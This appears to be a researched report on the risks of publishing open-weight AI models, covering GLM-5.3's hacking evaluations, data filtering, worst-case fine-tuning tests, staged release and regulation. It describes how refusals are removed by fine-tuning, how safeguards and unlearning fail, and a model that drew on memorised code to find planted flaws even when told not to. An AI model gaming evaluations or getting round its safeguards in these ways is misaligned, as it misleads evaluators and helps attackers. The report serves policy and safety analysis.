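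CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date". According to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), it also found the model clearly weaker than the best American models and about four months behind them on a combined measure.

Anthropic's report followed on 29 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders in April because of its hacking ability. The two models came out nearly level. The main results, as Vonk gives them, are:

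| Tester and test | GLM-5.3 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, ExploitBench | 61.1% | 100% (best US score) |
| CAISI, ExploitGym | 9.4% | 44.4% (best US score) |
| Anthropic, ExploitBench | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| Anthropic, exploits for open-source projects | 4% of 100 tasks | 6% (Claude Mythos Preview) |

On the last of these tests, GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had both scored zero. Fasano and colleagues also found that the safeguards on GLM-5.3 were weak and easy to get around.

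### Why the scores differ

The two ExploitBench results for GLM-5.3 look incompatible, since 50 of 410 is only 12.2%. But CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task and gave credit for partial success, while Anthropic counted every attempt separately and accepted only complete exploits. If a model succeeds on 12.2% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in three is:

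1 − (1 − 0.122)³ ≈ 32%

Partial credit could account for much of the remaining gap to 61.1%. Z.ai also scored ExploitBench generously, combining everything the model achieved on each of 41 tasks across three rounds, according to the model's Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*. Both ways of counting are useful to someone worried about attacks, because attackers can try repeatedly and keep the best result, but an exploit that only partly works may be worthless to them.

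Anthropic's test shows that the two models are broadly similar, but it can't show which is better. Their success rates, 12.2% and 13.7%, differ by 1.5 percentage points. With 410 attempts each, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to about 4.6 points in either direction. The true margin of error is probably wider, because 410 attempts at 41 tasks would be ten attempts at each, and a model that succeeds once at a task is likely to succeed at it again.

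CAISI's finding of a four-month gap and Anthropic's finding of near parity are also consistent. Anthropic compared GLM-5.3, which appeared in August, with a model it had announced in April. CAISI compared GLM-5.3 with the best American scores available in September, which were higher.

### Tests closer to real attacks

Benchmarks test models on isolated tasks with known solutions. Anthropic's researchers also worked with GLM-5.3 in longer sessions, which Vonk describes. In one, a researcher had the model examine a local copy of a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. It found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known flaw in Chrome into a working attack, a task that would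 have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

These demonstrations show that the model can do serious work cheaply, but not how often it succeeds or how it would perform for someone without expert knowledge. No other researcher attempted the same job with older tools, so there is no baseline for calculating the added risk.

The security company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out longer attacks. The model had to plan its way through 13 simulated scenarios based on real incidents, choosing a route and recovering from mistakes. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, and refused none. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular first saw similar results from a closed model in December 2025, with GPT-5.2. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled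 tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) notes that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

Irregular also found that when a test uses public software, a model can draw on its memory of the original code. In a separate exercise, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had compared the altered code with the version it remembered from training. The model repeatedly wrote out remembered code even when told not to. Cutting off internet access doesn't solve this, because the knowledge is in the weights.

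These tests may therefore overstate how well a model would do on private software it has never seen. Comparisons between models are less affected, since Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models. Memory also can't fully explain the browser session, where the flaws were new.

In another assessment, published on 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing attack code as the previous model, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026). GLM-5.3 came out only two months after GLM-5.2, so someone deciding whether to publish weights can't rely for long on an evaluation of an earlier version.

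### Who benefits from the findings

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because it sells access to closed models and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Anthropic ends its report by asking governments to test the successors to GLM-5.3. Vonk makes this point but accepts that Anthropic's concern may also be genuine.

The interest is a good reason to check Anthropic's claims. CAISI, Irregular and the Japanese institute have confirmed the most important one, that the model has strong hacking ability, and Z.ai advertised that ability. Anthropic's judgement that the release "significantly" increases what malicious actors can do is more debatable, because this marginal risk depends on what attackers could already use.

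The added risk of publishing GLM-5.3's weights depends on which models people could use instead. CAISI and Anthropic tested the higher-scoring American models with their safeguards switched off, and the public can't use them that way. Vonk notes that only vetted users can get American models with comparable hacking ability. For a criminal who would fail the vetting, the alternative to GLM-5.3 is an older open-weight model or a closed one that may refuse. Compared with those, GLM-5.3 probably adds a good deal of risk, even though it scores below the best closed models.

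Cost limits how many people can take advantage of the published weights. According to Vonk, the full GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the Flash version has 320 billion parameters. At 4 bits per weight, that takes up 160 GB. A criminal group can rent suitable machines easily enough, but a curious teenager can't run either model on an ordinary laptop.

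Z.ai presented the release as a benefit to defenders. According to Baptista and Chen, it argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools, and that a few companies should not control them. The argument has some merit. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after closed models had refused to help, and Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders. But nobody has published an estimate of how many attacks GLM-5.3 has helped prevent, so d in the worked example remains unknown.

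### The absence of reported attacks

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has helped build Ai2's open models, answered Anthropic on 6 October by pointing out that GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month and nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models.

Lambert's observation is worth more than OpenAI's similar remark about GPT-2 in 2019, because GLM-5.3 really was available to everyone. If the model had made devastating attacks easy for beginners, some signs would probably have appeared within weeks. It is much weaker evidence against a moderate rise in attacks. Suppose n attacks took place, and each had a probability d of being discovered, linked to GLM-5.3 and made public by early October. If the attacks are independent, the chance of hearing about none of them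 is:

P(no public attribution) = (1 − d)ⁿ

If there were ten attacks and each had a 5% chance of being publicly linked to the model, the chance that none would be linked is about 60%. If each had a 20% chance, that falls to about 11%. The 5% figure seems more realistic for so short a period, because victims may take months to discover a break-in, and more than half the reports in *AI Hacking Incidents* don't name the model.

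The October tests strengthened the evidence that the model is capable, but they can't show whether criminals are using it successfully. To find out whether Lambert was right, researchers would need to compare the number and severity of attacks before and after the release, and separate the effect of GLM-5.3 from that of other models released around the same time.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

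Researchers usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models in months. They score many models on a common scale and find when a closed model first matched the best open-weight one. On CAISI's scale of overall ability, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task, according to NIST (2026). A model that solves half of a set of tasks has odds of 1 to 1, so a model 400 points higher would have odds of 10 to 1 and solve about 91%.

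In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capabilities. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. On narrow cyber tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. By another measure, it matched Opus 4.5, which was seven months older.

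| Source | Open-weight model | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

The last estimate, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is based on an index that combines several cyber benchmarks. The estimates differ by a few months because they use different tests, but all put the gap at well under a year. A gap in months can understate the difference in ability when closed models are improving quickly. On ExploitGym, the best American score was almost five times that of GLM-5.3.

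### What the delay is worth

The delay gives defenders time to use strong closed models before attackers can download something similar. Anthropic used the delay this way with Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. They had between four and five months before the weights of GLM-5.3 became public.

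Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it and users install the repair. Suppose defenders find and fully repair 10% of the remaining flaws each month. After t months, the share left is 0.9ᵗ:

| Delay | Flaws remaining | Flaws repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 66% | 34% |
| 7 months | 48% | 52% |
| 10 months | 35% | 65% |

At this made-up rate, shortening the delay from ten months to four would nearly double the number of flaws left for attackers. Doubling the speed of repair to about 20% a month would leave 41% of the flaws after four months, almost as good as a ten-month delay at the original rate. Faster repairs also help against attackers who don't use AI, so they are worthwhile even if the estimates of the gap are wrong.

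The delay helps some organisations more than others. Large software companies can join a programme like Glasswing and send fixes to their users automatically. A hospital running old equipment may have to wait for a supplier or shut the equipment down to update it, and some devices no longer receive updates at all. Owners of those devices gain little from a few extra months unless they replace the devices or disconnect them from the internet in that time.

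## What a developer can do before publishing weights

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can choose what the model learns, train it to refuse harmful requests, test what it could do after a hostile user modifies it, and widen access gradually.

### Why refusals protect a download poorly

A model gives dangerous help only if it answers the request and the answer is correct:

chance of dangerous help = chance it answers × chance the answer is correct

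Refusal training lowers the share of dangerous questions a model answers but barely affects its ability to answer them correctly. Suppose a model answers 5% of dangerous questions and its answers are right 80% of the time. It then gives correct help on 4% of the questions. If someone removes its refusals and it answers everything, that figure rises to 80%. For a model that had never learned the subject and got only 10% of its answers right, the figure would rise to only 10%.

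*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier explanation of why refusals are so easy to remove. Fine-tuning rarely changes the abilities a model already has, and usually adds a thin "wrapper" over them. A little more training can then bring a covered ability back. Researchers at the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit AI security group, tested 21 leading open-weight models and could modify all of them to bypass their safety protections, according to the university's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*.

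Refusals can also disappear by accident. Companies routinely fine-tune models on their own documents, and several studies cited by O'Brien and colleagues found that even harmless fine-tuning can undo safeguards. A bank that fine-tunes a chat model on its own paperwork could make it less cautious without noticing.

Some researchers have tried to remove the knowledge itself from a finished model, a process called unlearning, but the results so far are poor. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it. Inventors of such defences often say their methods withstand thousands of examples, but Casper and colleagues found that even the best fail after several hundred training steps when other teams attack them. The methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

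### Leaving the knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance*, a paper from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tried to stop a model from learning the dangerous material at all. It used biology facts that are related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves, so the researchers could publish their models without giving anyone real help in making such weapons.

Reading hundreds of millions of documents with a language model would be very expensive, so the team built a two-stage filter. For the first stage, a Llama model picked out characteristic terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. A simple program then searched all the training text for those terms and flagged any document containing two or more. The search cleared about 92% of the pretraining documents at almost no cost.

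A word like "pathogen" also appears in harmless documents, such as a leaflet about washing your hands, so a second stage checked whether each flagged document was actually about the dangerous subject. This stage used a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. Filtering took a day and a half on 80 data-centre GPUs, and the classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

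The team then trained several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, the same design as the Pythia model of that size, and 550 billion tokens of training text. The usual rule of thumb gives the computing for each:

6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations

That is less than half the figure for GPT-NeoX-20B, which made it practical to train several versions and compare them. The team trained one model on all the data. For the strongly filtered model, it skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document. The weakly filtered model had the same pretraining, but in a final stage of 50 billion tokens the team used the classifier to let some flagged documents back in. The team repeated a little of the remaining text for the filtered models so that every model trained on the same amount.

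### What the filter cost

The strong filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in the final stage. With the classifier, the second figure fell to 4.96%. So the classifier considered nearly half of the flagged documents harmless:

(9.36 − 4.96) ÷ 9.36 ≈ 47%

The strong filter therefore removed a lot of ordinary text. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, and expect better classifiers to discard less of it.

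Despite this, the team saw no loss of ability outside biology when it tested the models on 53 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, and on common sense and reading comprehension. This is encouraging, but the models were weak for their size. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model scored 50% on a public biology test, and used the remaining computing power for filtering experiments. A gap in specialised knowledge might matter more in a stronger model that people rely on for difficult work. The team also warns that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests don't detect.

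Filtering would remove facts that some users legitimately need, as a vaccine researcher might. A company with a closed model could keep those facts in a separate database and open it to trusted customers, as the team suggests, but the developer of a downloadable model can't limit the knowledge to certain users.

### How long the effect lasted

A multiple-choice test can overstate what a model knows. The biology test, WMDP-Bio, has four possible answers to each question, so guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The team dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. It also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately, without comparing it to the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

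The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on text about the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, and the models' scores stayed low. That is more than ten times as much training as the best earlier defences could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either. The same Wikipedia training soon undid circuit breaking, a leading alternative that scrambles a model's internal activity when a dangerous subject comes up.

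Three hundred million tokens is only about 0.05% of the text the models had already been trained on, and each attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs of the kind that can be rented. Anyone able to run such an attack could probably run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues accept this, but think the main obstacle would be finding good training text. The WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material should be harder to collect than their harmless substitute.

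Casper and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, say it is unclear how much of an obstacle this would be. It probably depends on the attacker. A government laboratory could assemble a suitable dataset, but it has its own experts and so would gain less from the model. A novice would gain the most and would find it hardest to tell good material from bad. If that is right, filtering works best against the people whom a model would help most.

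### When the prompt contains the answer

A model can use information in its prompt that it never learned during training. To test this, the team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when they were given the relevant abstract with each question.

This gap is serious because many models can now search the web. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the abstracts, so the two methods work well together. But every defence failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and gave them the abstracts.

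O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the information, a person could find it too, so the model may add little. Casper and colleagues are less sure, because human experts are better than beginners at finding answers online, and the same may be true of models that know a subject. If so, a filtered model would search badly, which would favor filtering, but nobody seems to have tested this on large models and realistic tasks.

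The team also tried replacing the missing facts with false ones. Claude rewrote the biology documents with subtle errors in one version and very obvious errors in another, and the researchers mixed the results into the last stage of training. The models took slightly longer to learn the real facts afterwards, but their test scores often went up. The researchers suspect that the models still learned enough from the false text about how biology is written to help them guess.

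### Objections and later evidence

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss, its open-weight release of August 2025, seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*. OpenAI had filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. After they trained both models to comply with dangerous requests, the two got similar scores on biology, so halving the data had made no substantial difference.

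Halving is much milder than removal, which helps reconcile the two results. If a fact appears in 200 documents, halving them still leaves about 100 chances to learn it, while the strong filter would ideally leave none. The comparison between gpt-oss and o4-mini was also less controlled because they differ in other ways, whereas the *Deep Ignorance* models were built to differ mainly in their training text. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work, but that its success may depend on how a developer does it. They add that precise comparisons are difficult because developers often don't disclose how much they removed.

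Casper and colleagues cite several other studies in which filtering limited what a model knew about a whole technical field. It worked less well on narrow scientific topics and did little about toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests. Some models trained without toxic text became easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better on scientific knowledge than on toxicity because a scientific fact is precise and comes from a small number of documents, whereas a model can pick up rudeness almost anywhere and may need to recognise abuse to avoid it.

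Hacking is a harder case for filtering than biology because defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can separate defensive from offensive knowledge. Removing everything useful to an attacker would probably also make a model worse at programming, which many customers need it for. Filtering is therefore least useful against hacking abilities like those of GLM-5.3.

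It is also uncertain whether filtering works as well on much larger models. Suppose 0.1% of the training text covers a dangerous subject and a filter catches 99% of it. The filter would miss 5.5 million tokens in a training set of 550 billion, and 300 million in a set of 30 trillion, which is about as many as *Deep Ignorance* used in its attacks. Those tokens would probably teach a model less when scattered among other text than they would in concentrated training, but larger models also learn more from each example. A developer may not find out that its filter was too weak until the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again.

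### Measuring the worst case

Many developers test an open-weight model by measuring how often it refuses dangerous requests. Wallace and colleagues point out that this tests the model only as released, and a determined attacker would modify it. So before releasing gpt-oss, they made the most dangerous versions of it they could and tested those.

The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models further, using OpenAI's own methods. One version stopped refusing requests and kept its general abilities. They then trained other versions to be as capable as possible in hacking and, with access to web search, in biology.

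They compared the results with o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models, and for biology with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking:

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical biology knowledge that is rarely written down | 1 point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
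| Long answers on biological threats | Lower | Too close to call |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Four tests by the non-profit SecureBio, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |
| Hacking competitions for professionals | Lower | Not compared |
| Simulated computer networks | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

OpenAI mainly wanted to know whether the model reached the level the company calls "High", which in biology means the model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and decided that the modified model fell short of that level in both biology and hacking. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what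 was already available, and say their results contributed to the decision to publish.

The extra training helped much more in biology than in hacking. Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding web search. Neither helped with hacking, because gpt-oss had never refused those tests and rarely found anything useful online. It mostly failed for reasons such as managing its time badly or stopping too soon. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional competition task to solve 75% of them. That might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but an intruder on a live network could hardly fail hundreds of times without being noticed.

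### How far to trust the gpt-oss result

Worst-case testing is a clear improvement on counting refusals, and OpenAI published enough detail for others to criticise its method. One weakness is that OpenAI did not give the other open-weight models the same hostile training. Their worst-case scores were probably higher than the scores it used, so the comparison makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was.

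Other weaknesses may have made the tests understate the risk. The team had little specialised training data, used fairly simple tools, and did not try restoring the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. The tests also measured what was possible in mid-2025, and a real attacker can wait for better tools. The "small" overall difference is partly a result of averaging, because gpt-oss was clearly better than the other open-weight models tested on the unpublished protocols. An attacker who mainly needed that skill would have gained more than the average suggests.

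OpenAI also tested its own product and decided for itself what was safe enough. SecureBio's involvement helps, but it ran only some of the biology tests and couldn't include two of the three open-weight competitors because they came out too late.

### Thinking Machines' procedure for Inkling

*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which Thinking Machines Lab published on 31 July 2026, sets out a broader procedure. The company had recently released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. It argues that a safe release depends on both the model and how ready the world is for it.

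For the model, Thinking Machines asks which harmful tasks it can complete, how accessible it is and what happens if someone removes its safeguards. It tested the two Inklings in three ways:

- Its own staff tested dangerous knowledge in fields such as biology and hacking, whether the models could put it to use, and their response to a wide range of harmful requests. One set of tests covered 17 languages and included images and audio.
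- Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. FAR.AI looked at hacking and at chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Scale AI covered general misuse, and Handshake AI covered vulnerable users.
- In a fine-tuning study, the company tried to bring out the models' most dangerous abilities, much as OpenAI had done.

Thinking Machines also considered whether the models' handling of images and audio, or the ease of customising them, could make existing dangers easier to exploit. This is useful because Wallace and colleagues had assumed that the added risk depended only on test scores, which they listed as a limitation. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

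That conclusion is less reassuring if the models it refers to are themselves dangerous. GLM-5.3 came out a few weeks later with much stronger hacking abilities, so a developer applying the same standard in September could have published a more dangerous model than in July. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues had advised developers to consider the total risk as well as the added risk.

### Preparing defenders

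The second half of the procedure is about defenders. Thinking Machines Lab wants organisations to be able to repair their systems early or catch an attack in progress, and wants researchers to build defensive tools that use AI. Organisations and researchers both need capable models for this, but widening access also gives more potential attackers access.

A developer can release a model in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. It might start by offering the model through an API that it monitors, letting customers fine-tune the model on the developer's own computers, or giving vetted defenders access first. At each stage, the developer chooses the most open option that the evidence supports. A model that is too risky to publish today may become safe enough later, once defenders have improved their protections.

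Releasing a model in stages is more flexible than a single decision to publish or not, and it lets a developer learn from real use while it can still intervene. The early stages can't reveal everything, because a criminal has little reason to attempt something serious through a monitored API if the weights will be public in a month. Thinking Machines adds that the stages have to move quickly, or what defenders learn will be out of date. But organisations that are slow to make repairs, such as hospitals with old equipment, need more time.

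### Mistral Large 4 and Amazon Ergo

Mistral Large 4 has a trillion parameters and is unusually good at finding and reproducing security flaws. Mistral opened it to the public through an API on 6 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by the end of the month. In the meantime, it gave security companies, vetted partners and state authorities a version with fewer restrictions so that they could look for dangers in realistic conditions.

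This was a real staged release, though a short one, and Mistral set the date for publishing the weights before the testing had finished. According to Mistral, three weeks of further training during the release greatly improved the model's coding and defensive security skills. Its score on one test of work in a computer terminal rose from 28% to 41%. The partners' findings on the early October version may therefore understate what the published model can do.

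Mistral also disclosed that the final model refused 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, the highest rate it had measured for an open model. A business can use this figure to judge how the model will treat careless or badly behaved users, but it is little help in predicting misuse by attackers, who can alter the weights after Mistral releases them.

Even for unmodified models, there is reason to be cautious about the refusal rates in the same chart. GLM-5.3 has a rate of 87% there, yet it refused none of the simulated attacks in Irregular's tests. Mistral's tests used requests from well-known public collections, and a model can learn to decline those while still helping with a long technical task that looks like ordinary security work.

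Mistral also treats excessive refusals as a danger. It says that leading closed models score near zero on a test of reproducing and repairing known flaws because they refuse the task, and that defenders can't risk losing access during an attack. Hugging Face had much the same problem in July. In *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, Nolan (2026) describes the model as a pitch to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI.

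Amazon (2026) announced its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December and promoted it mainly for its performance, speed and price. Ergo ranked first among American open-weight models on all seven coding benchmarks that Amazon reported, and it cost $1.41 per task on Amazon's own programming test. Amazon wrote its own licence for the model. It also advertises that customers can adapt Ergo with their own data. This is a benefit of open weights, but such fine-tuning can accidentally weaken refusals even when its purpose is harmless.

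A customer can compare the two models' coding scores to a tenth of a percentage point. But neither those scores nor a refusal rate measures how the models would behave after a hostile user had changed them, which is what the public most needs to know about a release that no one can withdraw.

### How immature the methods are

Casper and colleagues identify 16 open technical problems in making open-weight models safer, and group them into five areas. They also read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded language models released in 2025, one from each developer, to see which of these areas the reports mentioned:

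| Area | Open problems | Models whose reports mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing safer training data | 3 | 6 of 10 |
| Training a model to resist tampering | 3 | 0 of 10 |
| Testing modified versions | 4 | 1 of 10 |
| Technical methods for staged release | 3 | 0 of 10 |
| Tracing models after release | 3 | 0 of 10 |

The only surveyed model with reported tests of modified versions was gpt-oss. The report for GLM-4.5, a forerunner of GLM-5.3, covered none of the five areas. A developer may have safeguards that it doesn't describe, but outsiders can't check them. The survey covers models released by October 2025, so it doesn't include Inkling, whose developer did report tests of modified versions.

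Testing is more developed than most of the other areas, but it has no agreed standard. A defence can withstand one kind of attack and fail against another, and trying every combination would cost far too much. A developer could therefore choose attacks that its model withstands and truthfully report that it passed.

Some methods of staged release would let people run most of a model themselves while the developer keeps an essential part on its own server. This would preserve some control, but it is slow because the two parts have to exchange data for every token. Researchers also don't yet know how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing part. A developer could instead publish a model in encrypted form, so that it works only with the developer's cooperation. Current methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, about the size of the smallest Pythia and less than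 a thousandth the size of gpt-oss-120b.

A developer can hide an identifying mark in a model's weights to help trace copies, but quantization, fine-tuning or merging can make the mark undetectable. Most of the uncensored models on Hugging Face are compressed copies, so the marks may fail on the files investigators would most want to trace. In principle, a developer could also use cryptography to prove that it had left dangerous text out of the training data, without revealing the data itself. For a model with billions of parameters, this still takes too much computation to be practical.

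Casper and colleagues also note that companies have limited incentives to solve these problems. A developer that filters its data pays for the work and may lose customers who wanted the missing knowledge, while most of the benefit goes to people who will never use the model.

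## The dispute over openness and the rules governments have made

Governments can give developers a reason to pay for safeguards that mainly protect other people by requiring tests or making developers liable for harm. Such rules could also prevent some open-weight releases. As of early December 2026, the United States, the European Union and China had not banned open-weight models, and the main rules in force treated them like closed models or set lighter requirements for them.

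### The positions of 2023

In October 2023, a few months after two senators questioned Meta about the LLaMA leak, EleutherAI's executive director, Stella Biderman, gave a statement to a Senate forum on AI. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, she argued that secrecy was holding back both science and safety.

The main example was Minerva, a mathematics model that Google developed in 2022 and kept private, so mathematicians could not use it. Google and several academics then built a second model on top of it to help with formal proofs, but the academics lost access when the project ended. EleutherAI released its own mathematics models, and researchers at more than a dozen universities wrote to say they looked forward to using them.

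Biderman said the filters on commercial models were "much better at making models look safe than actually be safe", and that companies regularly suspended the accounts of researchers who tested the models' limits. Biderman also asked for more public computing power for researchers and clear rules on copyright and AI training, both of which EleutherAI stood to benefit from.

Biderman criticized closed models with good reason but did not discuss in the statement what a malicious person could do with downloaded weights. Much of the case for transparency also depended on developers publishing their training data, which most developers of open-weight models don't do.

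Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford, had taken a more cautious view a month earlier in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They accepted that openness had worked well for software and for most AI models so far. But they expected some models to become capable enough that publishing the weights would do more harm than good, at least at first.

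Seger and colleagues considered three benefits of openness: outside evaluation, faster progress and wider control over AI. They thought developers could provide part of each without publishing weights, for example by giving researchers supervised access or giving the public a say in how a company runs its models. They also doubted the comparison with ordinary open-source software. Its maintainers can release a fix when someone finds a bug, but a dangerous ability in a model is harder to fix, and people who want to use that ability will keep the old version.

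The two positions are partly compatible, because Biderman was mostly talking about the models of 2023 and Seger and colleagues about later ones. EleutherAI had itself said in 2021 that it would not publish some models. The two sides had no agreed test for when a model had become too dangerous.

### Rules from 2024 to June 2026

| Measure | Status | What it asks of someone who publishes weights |
|---|---|---|
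| US telecommunications agency's report, July 2024 | Advice | Nothing; the government should watch the risks |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Vetoed | Tests and precautions that also cover cheaply modified copies |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Law | Less paperwork than for a closed model, unless the model poses a "systemic risk" |
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Policy | Nothing; the government should encourage open models |
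| US executive order, June 2026 | In force | Early access for the government, if the developer agrees |

At President Biden's request, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in 2024. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with warning signs and act if the risk grew. CAISI's assessments of Chinese models in 2026 are monitoring of this kind. The NTIA did not, however, name a level of risk that would justify restrictions.

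In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers would have had to test these models, follow a written safety plan and be able to shut down every copy under their own control. Since the shutdown rule did not extend to copies on other people's computers, a company could still have published weights.

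Modified copies were the harder problem for open-weight developers. SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care that these copies would not cause a catastrophe, unless someone else had spent more than $10 million fine-tuning them. Removing refusals costs a tiny fraction of that, so developers would have had to plan for uncensored versions of their own models. The rule would have given them an incentive they now lack to build safeguards that survive tampering. Opponents, including Meta, feared that companies would stop publishing weights instead.

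Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. This is a fair criticism of a size limit, but it doesn't explain why the largest models should be left alone too. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that requires the biggest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish weights.

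### The European exemption

Of these measures, only the EU AI Act has a special rule for open models. EleutherAI had supported such a rule during negotiations over the law, asking the EU in a paper to treat open-source development separately and set proportionate requirements.

Article 53(2) of the Act exempts developers of models with public weights and a free and open-source licence from preparing technical documents for regulators or for companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of the training data. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the exemption does not apply to models that the EU classes as posing a systemic risk.

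The EU presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the usual rule of thumb gives:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

That is almost four times the limit. The largest original LLaMA model, at about 5.5 × 10²³, was far below it, but its non-commercial licence would not have counted as free and open-source.

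A developer above the limit may still publish its weights, but it must first assess and reduce serious risks, and later report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties suit a company that runs its own model. A developer can't protect public weights from theft, and it may never hear about an incident involving a copy on someone else's computer, so in practice it has to do most of the required work before release.

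### Washington's shift towards early testing

In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the Trump administration presented open models as an American advantage that could become a global standard. It left the decision to publish weights to developers and proposed making computing power easier for start-ups and academics to obtain. It also asked officials to evaluate Chinese models, so its support for openness applied mainly to American models.

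By the following summer, officials were more worried about hacking. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, three agencies had 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

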